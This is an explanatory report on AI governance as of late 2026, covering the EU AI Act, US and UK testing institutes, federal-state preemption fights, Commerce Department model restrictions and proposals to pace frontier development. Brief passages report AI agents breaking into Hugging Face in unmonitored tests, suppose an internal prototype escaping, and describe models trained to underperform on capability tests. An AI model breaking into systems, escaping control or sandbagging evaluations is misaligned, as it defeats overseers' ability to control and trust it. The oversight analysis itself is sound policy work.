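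The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations, so the long process at least let them respond to ChatGPT.

Model generations are shorter now, and Samuel Hammond estimates that they last three to six months. The AI Act's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect 51 months after the law was proposed. At that pace, a new law would take effect 8 to 17 generations after its proposal. California's SB 53 took effect just under a year after it was introduced, or two to four generations, though legislators had already spent most of 2024 arguing over a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

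A law that takes a long time to pass can still be up to date when it takes effect. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors should work for almost any model. Rules that depend on a technical number go out of date much faster, which is why the AI Act lets the Commission change the amount of training computation that triggers its strictest duties without new legislation.

### The institutes that test models

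The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models for their governments. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also enforces the AI Act.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | €46.5 million at its creation |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 125, many working on other AI policy |
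| Power over developers | None; companies give access voluntarily | None; companies give access voluntarily | Can demand documents and access, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and the institutes may have grown since. The American figure also leaves out the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs classified tests of AI models under a June 2026 executive order, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

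Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend at least $720 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, or about $82 million an hour. One hour of that spending roughly equals the British institute's annual budget, and about seven minutes of it equals CAISI's $10 million.

The comparison shows that governments could afford far more testing, and that any developer can outbid them for staff. It doesn't show that the institutes are thousands of times too small, because most of the $720 billion pays for buildings and chips, and an evaluator can test a model without building the data centre used to train it. It would be fairer to compare the institutes' budgets with what developers spend on their own safety testing, but developers don't publish that figure.

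The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs more than 7,000 people to certify aircraft and inspect airlines, yet it relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. An AI regulator with a hundred testers would have to rely even more on developers.

### What the rules require in December 2026

| | Before training | Internal use | Release |
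|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the largest general-purpose models | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computation threshold | Few duties if the model never reaches the EU market | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, but there is no check on each training run | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
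| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | Largely follows California, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Developers may offer the government up to 30 days' early access |

None of these rules requires a developer to get government permission before training, using or releasing a model. They cover internal use least well, although an internal prototype took part in the Hugging Face break-in. California's summaries might have mentioned such a system, but possibly not until three months later.

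The penalties also differ. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €400 billion could owe €12 billion. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic's fixed commitments to Google and Amazon cost it every 18 minutes.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Developers don't have to comply with the RAISE Act until January 2027. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Illinois also passed a transparency law in 2026, with Anthropic's support.

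In Europe, the delay mainly affects high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties that apply to these systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU fast-tracked the change because the original deadline was August 2, 2026. It published the final text on July 24, nine days before that deadline.

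Stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education and credit now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, according to the National Law Review. AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The change kept the duties on general-purpose models and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. So the postponement did little to loosen the rules on frontier developers, but people must wait 16 months longer for protection from bad hiring systems.

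### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state rules.

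The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. That is probably generally right, since overriding a state law normally takes an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. But a threat can lead a state to change its law even if the threat would fail in court. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a version that EPIC says drops many safety and testing requirements.

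Congress could settle the matter, but a simple ban on state rules has proved unpopular. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of frontier developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

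The same two members sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. In November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of that version. Courts would then have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, the federal one requires more tests but gives companies longer to report an incident.

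### The government as gatekeeper

In 2026, the federal government showed that it can act quickly without Congress. On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry.

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from the investor David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order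 Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 days. It makes participation voluntary and rules out any compulsory licence, although Tech Policy Press notes that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI".

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The company said the demonstration it had seen involved only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

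On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Trahan's objection: "No law. No process. No oversight."

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" because it can also cut off their countries.

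These actions weaken the claim that governments are too slow. The order against Fable 5 came within days of its launch and lasted 18 days, a small part of the time between model generations. But officials had no published standard to apply, so outsiders can't tell whether they stopped a dangerous model or overreacted to a minor flaw, and rival developers can't tell how to avoid a similar order.

The voluntary testing system that followed is just as hard to judge. The administration finished its framework by August 3, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The White House accord followed later that month.

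A government that controls access to new models can also hinder other evaluators. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cites reporting by Politico. One argument for this is security, because a spy could steal any extra copy or login. But if a developer allows 30 days for testing and the US review takes 25, that leaves five days for the British institute, which has more experience testing frontier models than almost any other public body.

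### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely partly on statements by the companies' executives, such as Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

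California's Unfair Competition Law lets private groups ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. A complaint by nonprofits against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lists five practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The complaint also accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that usually involves harms such as pollution.

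The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that such a loss can be enough, in a case between the state's medical association and the insurer Aetna. Winning the rest of the case looks much harder. No statute forbids training a powerful model, so the judge would have to decide how much risk to the public is unreasonable, a question legislators have avoided for years. The executives' warnings show that they foresaw a danger, but don't prove that a disaster is likely.

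The court order the nonprofits seek would bind five rivals at once, so each could stop without losing ground to the other four. Most forms of oversight lack that advantage, including Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI. In September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside supervision, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that rules should apply to the whole industry. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending two months later. No court has ruled on the nonprofits' claims either, and developers in China and elsewhere would be free to continue regardless of what a California judge decided.

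### Would existing law be enough?

Opponents of new AI statutes can point to how much governments already do under existing law. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI under laws that aren't specific to AI, over harm that they say ChatGPT caused to its users. Specialist agencies know their own fields, and a vehicle regulator can take a fleet of robotaxis off the freeway within days. Liability also adapts without new legislation, because a company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of.

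Liability works best for harms that are common, have identifiable victims and cost less than the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. Liability therefore gives it a fifth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Sector regulators, such as those for cars, drugs or banks, also have no obvious authority over an internal prototype that escapes from a test and falls outside their sectors.

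Rules that can be updated could cover some of these cases. Amodei suggests that private evaluators could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. They could hire faster than a government agency and update their tests with each new model. But developers would prefer a lenient evaluator, a problem Anderson warned about in product security, so the government would still need enough experts to check the evaluators' work.

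One objection to early rules is that they protect large companies, because the cost of complying can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $100 billion in annual revenue and 10% at one with $100 million. Europe's privacy law offers some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect in 2018, and that the vendors' market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

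Frontier rules are meant to avoid this by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which can afford them. Amodei's proposal would require outside testing only above a threshold of computing power, and would let the government block a release over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Anthropic has an interest in supporting such rules because it is already big enough to comply, but a start-up far below the threshold would have no obligations under the proposal. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having fewer firms even reduces the danger.

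The better argument against acting early is that too little is known about the risks. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form they would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency rules first and now wants binding ones. Waiting to pass binding rules makes sense only if legislators can act quickly once the evidence arrives.

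### Delays from technology and delays from politics

A delay in oversight can be attributed to the technology if it would not have happened had AI stopped improving. Evaluators' delays are of this kind, because they would soon have caught up if their tests had not gone out of date with every release. So are legislators' delays, because they would have been writing rules for a technology that was no longer improving, without much of the uncertainty that Amodei describes.

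The speed of AI had nothing to do with the 12-day hold on Trump's order, the weeks in which the testing framework stayed secret, or Colorado's retreat from its own law. It partly explains Congress's failure to pass a statute, since members had good reason to be unsure in 2023. But by late 2026 they were mostly in a dispute over power, arguing about whether federal law should replace state law.

Europe's postponement is also mixed evidence on whether oversight can keep up. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems missed their deadline, which left companies without standards to follow. But the Commission was also trying to reduce the burden on business, and hiring and credit software changes slowly enough for regulators to write rules for it. The EU passed the postponement in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original law. Changing a few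 dates is much easier than writing a statute, but a firm deadline clearly helped.

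## Attempts to slow the race by agreement, law or example

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers stopped. Most of the attempts in 2026 aim for pacing, which is milder than a pause, but much of the pressure now comes from inside the companies.

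### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which has gathered more than 1,200 signatures. Its central request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is for the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require.

The letter called for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown by a particular date, which made it easier to support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Around the same time, OpenAI also joined Nvidia, Microsoft and most other big technology companies in a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, which Anthropic didn't sign. The two requests are hard to combine because nobody can recall a model once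 its weights are public.

The letter did give the idea a name and visible support among the people who build the models. The AI Futures Project drafted its proposals for American rules within about a week. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrowed the letter's title for an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting slower progress now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

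The essay proposes that each developer give independent "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, but the other steps depend on the agreement of other developers and governments.

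### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

| Layer | Who does the checking |
|---|---|
| Controls on frontier models | The company |
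| Internal monitoring | The company |
| Independent audits | Outsiders |
| Board oversight | The company's directors |

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. "Morally binding" is about as strong as the commitment gets, though the signatories left room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

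These layers could still prevent accidents. For example, a competent auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei also credits the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Nothing in the accord limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a signatory can keep every promise in it and still race its competitors. The administration didn't intend to set such a limit. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

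### Anthropic slows down alone

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

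As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It has also paused model launches. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points to another sacrifice described in the essay: Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there, the move could matter more than the delay, because the extra safety work would continue after January.

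Another commenter asked whether the pause was real, since a developer that has just finished pretraining one group of models might spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway and could call an ordinary gap in its schedule a sacrifice. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a blatant deception. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could answer the question better than either commenter by comparing the delay with the company's training schedule from before the decision.

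### How much time the steps buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example supplied several inputs to Gan's economic model.

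The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach various levels of ability and how much each level speeds up further research. The forecasters compare the arrival dates with and without a policy under a wide range of assumptions about how AI develops, and the median is the middle result.

The six-week wait sets Anthropic back only a few days because its research continues. Its staff can test ideas on smaller models and use existing ones to write code, so the new model should benefit from what they learn before pretraining begins in January. Losing two to three days out of 42 is equivalent to research running about 5% to 7% slower for six weeks. Lifland thinks the modelled delay is slightly too short.

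The figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops someone from stealing the weights, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if the dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate how much such a period would delay three milestones. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

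| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous. The delay grows over time because slower research postpones the next model, which then has to wait too. Gould and Bostock explain what limits this growth: researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind.

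In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, a 60-day wait would delay that point by about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

All these numbers come from one group's model of a process nobody has observed, and the group favours stronger measures. In the model, AI also does much to speed up research. If AI contributes less than that, a waiting period will delay progress less, but the explosion it is meant to slow will also be smaller.

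### What a law could require

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements:

| Element | What developers or the government would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin training it or using it internally, and publish serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use |
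| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives them roughly the access an employee has |
| A speed limit | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Models that reach certain levels of capability can't go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security |

This would fill the largest gap in current rules, which barely cover what developers do with a model before release. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks models, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without any published standard. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that a procedure can end the disputes, because nobody can yet measure these risks well enough.

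The law would mainly set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas, much as in Representative Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Amodei also insists that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate.

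The AI Futures Project's proposals from the summer go further. They start with a temporary pause, during which developers would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group calls this a stopgap that the government could order with almost no preparation. Companies might stockpile training data, and their staff would still find ways to run models more efficiently, but the companies couldn't train frontier models.

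After the pause, the government could set quotas, perhaps requiring developers to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Gan's model suggests that both quotas are necessary, because a safety quota alone leaves racing developers free to use the rest for capability research.

Developers might pass off capability research as safety research, and auditors would struggle to tell the difference. The AI Futures Project would therefore make them publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety quota, with a few exceptions. A company that cheated would pay for the computing power and give the findings to its competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing the company's best secret methods, which most need testing. The group suggests starting with a quota of about 5% while everyone learns how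 to do this.

An alternative to quotas is to bar developers from using a model for capability research until some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. This is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The public would probably get new models before the developers' own research teams could use them, which would reverse the usual order and give outsiders time to find problems.

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal is to have independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The government might then require each company to stay below about 1% a month. If three companies were at that level, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that this is not a cautious limit and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.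 It chose the number as an example of what the United States might manage alone while staying ahead of China.

A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design, not only for going slowly. But the assessors would face pressure from companies, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. By December the group had decided not to base pacing on such safety cases for now, and Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

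Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about when strict limits should begin. They are confident about starting once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some would start now, while others think that would do little or no good. All want trials of milder limits immediately.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

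Satellite images can show that a company has built a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Evaluators embedded in the company could check its records. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with this access, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties would be enough to enforce American rules.

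Companies might still cheat by training a model to do badly on tests of its research ability, or by paying another firm to generate training data and count the work as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying such data or training on their customers' data, and have automated auditors look for signs of deliberate underperformance. Unlike human auditors, copies of an AI auditor could have their memories wiped after examining trade secrets.

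Evaluators would also need permission to tell rivals what they find. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can risk stopping only if its competitors quickly learn that it has stopped. An evaluator who reports privately to OpenAI's board gives Anthropic no reason to slow down. The two companies would need regular confirmation that each was keeping to the limit, but they wouldn't have to exchange technical details.

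Verification between countries is much harder, because a government can hide whole data centres and tamper with equipment. The AI Futures Project suggests installing devices that monitor traffic between chips, and modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Engineers would have to develop much of this equipment, and until it works, countries that wanted a quick pause might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

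### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output, and courts usually won't accept a good motive as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

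Such agreements warrant suspicion. In the simple contest model, two firms raise their profits by agreeing to spend less. AI developers that agreed to train fewer models would also save a lot of money, and their customers might pay more for worse products, even if the developers promised to put safety first.

Antitrust law mainly affects private agreements between companies about how fast to develop AI. No such agreement is needed for Anthropic to delay its own training, or for a law to impose the same requirement on every developer. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the US constitution protects joint petitions to the government. Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend than limits on output, which may be one reason companies have found it easier to promise audits than a slower pace.

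### Rivals that keep going

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not anyone joins it. In an earlier post, he compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after the second essay, changes the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

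Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would delay that AI by 84 days. His figure is higher than the one implied by the AI Futures Project's model because he generously assumes that nothing else advances during the waits. Amodei supports a law requiring a longer wait but, as Häggström complains, won't adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and other rivals will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without conditions.

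A commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a rough calculation, which assumes that the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic leads, even in a hurry, and only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic stopped while the others carried on, that chance would fall by 20 points. By this reasoning, Amodei can ask everyone to slow down, Anthropic included, while refusing to stop alone.

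The conclusion depends entirely on the gap between those two numbers, and every developer is tempted to believe it would be the safest winner. If OpenAI's executives make the same calculation with the names reversed, both companies will race for the sake of safety. The calculation also assumes that stopping has no influence on anybody else. Supporters of a unilateral stop, who call their position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), dispute this. They hope a leading developer's decision to give up billions of dollars would persuade governments in a way that essays have not.

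Both arguments allow for partial restraint. In Gan's model, if one developer cuts its research, the risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. The AI Futures Project thinks companies could also slow down in small steps, each responding to what the others had just done, if they all trusted the same risk assessments. But any of them could restart the race by abandoning the slowdown.

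### China

Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months. However, it estimates that if American developers halted, Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods.

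A 60-to-90-day waiting period that delays white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that year, but it could use up most of a lead of 4 to 8 months. The shorter lead may be the relevant one, because a waiting period restricts what developers do with new models internally but doesn't stop them from selling access. Chinese companies could therefore go on learning from those models' answers.

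Pacing could also protect the American lead. American developers can't yet defend their model weights against a determined government, so if they build a superhuman model quickly, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project argues that American developers could end up further ahead by improving security first, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for postponing its training run. The United States could also speed up again if China got too close. Amodei would combine a slower pace with tighter controls on chip exports.

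None of these measures would delay the race by many years. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei seems to expect that good choices at home can make the risk very small, which Lifland doubts.

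The political prospects for an agreement are not encouraging. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it does not slow AI development. Within days of the announcement, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

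### People who would wait longer for the benefits

Slowing AI development could also harm people by delaying medical cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Suppose AI will eventually prevent 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. Getting there 126 days later would mean about 3.5 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Whether people accept the delay will therefore depend on whether they consider such a disaster a serious possibility and whether they expect companies to use the extra time well.

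David Sacks, the investor who reportedly helped persuade Trump to postpone the May order on AI testing, is one of the sceptics. In August 2025, while advising the White House on AI, he argued that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and competition was keeping any one company from dominating. That October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was exaggerating the dangers to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

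The first argument is now weaker in one respect, because AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. The leading companies are still close together, but in the economic models a close race makes developers less careful. The charge of regulatory capture does not apply well to the six-week delay, because Anthropic imposed the delay only on itself. The charge is a fairer objection to the proposed law, which would suit a large company with evaluators already in place. Like other frontier rules, however, the law would mostly not apply to small start-ups.

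Pacing also needn't take anything away from people who use AI today. Under the AI Futures Project's quotas, developers would have to use most of their chips to serve customers, so existing models might become cheaper and more widely available. Hospitals and laboratories are far from using everything those models can do. But they would have to wait for better models, and would lose more with each month of delay.

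### Whether other developers have followed

| Step | Anthropic | Other developers, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Committed in September and has begun working with them | OpenAI promised the same in September; the accord advocates similar steps |
| Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | No matching delay reported |
| Wait before using new models for capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | No matching wait reported |

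OpenAI has slowed down in other ways. It paused training after the Hugging Face break-in and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI "also wants to pace". But OpenAI paused training when it had an embarrassing incident to answer for, whereas Anthropic acted without one.

The second essay was only a few days old in early December, so rivals had had little time to respond. They may also wait to see what Anthropic loses from its six-week delay. If its next model arrives in the spring and customers haven't left, a delay of that length will look manageable to other developers. If a competitor uses those weeks to take its customers, Amodei will find it harder to persuade anyone to copy the next delay.
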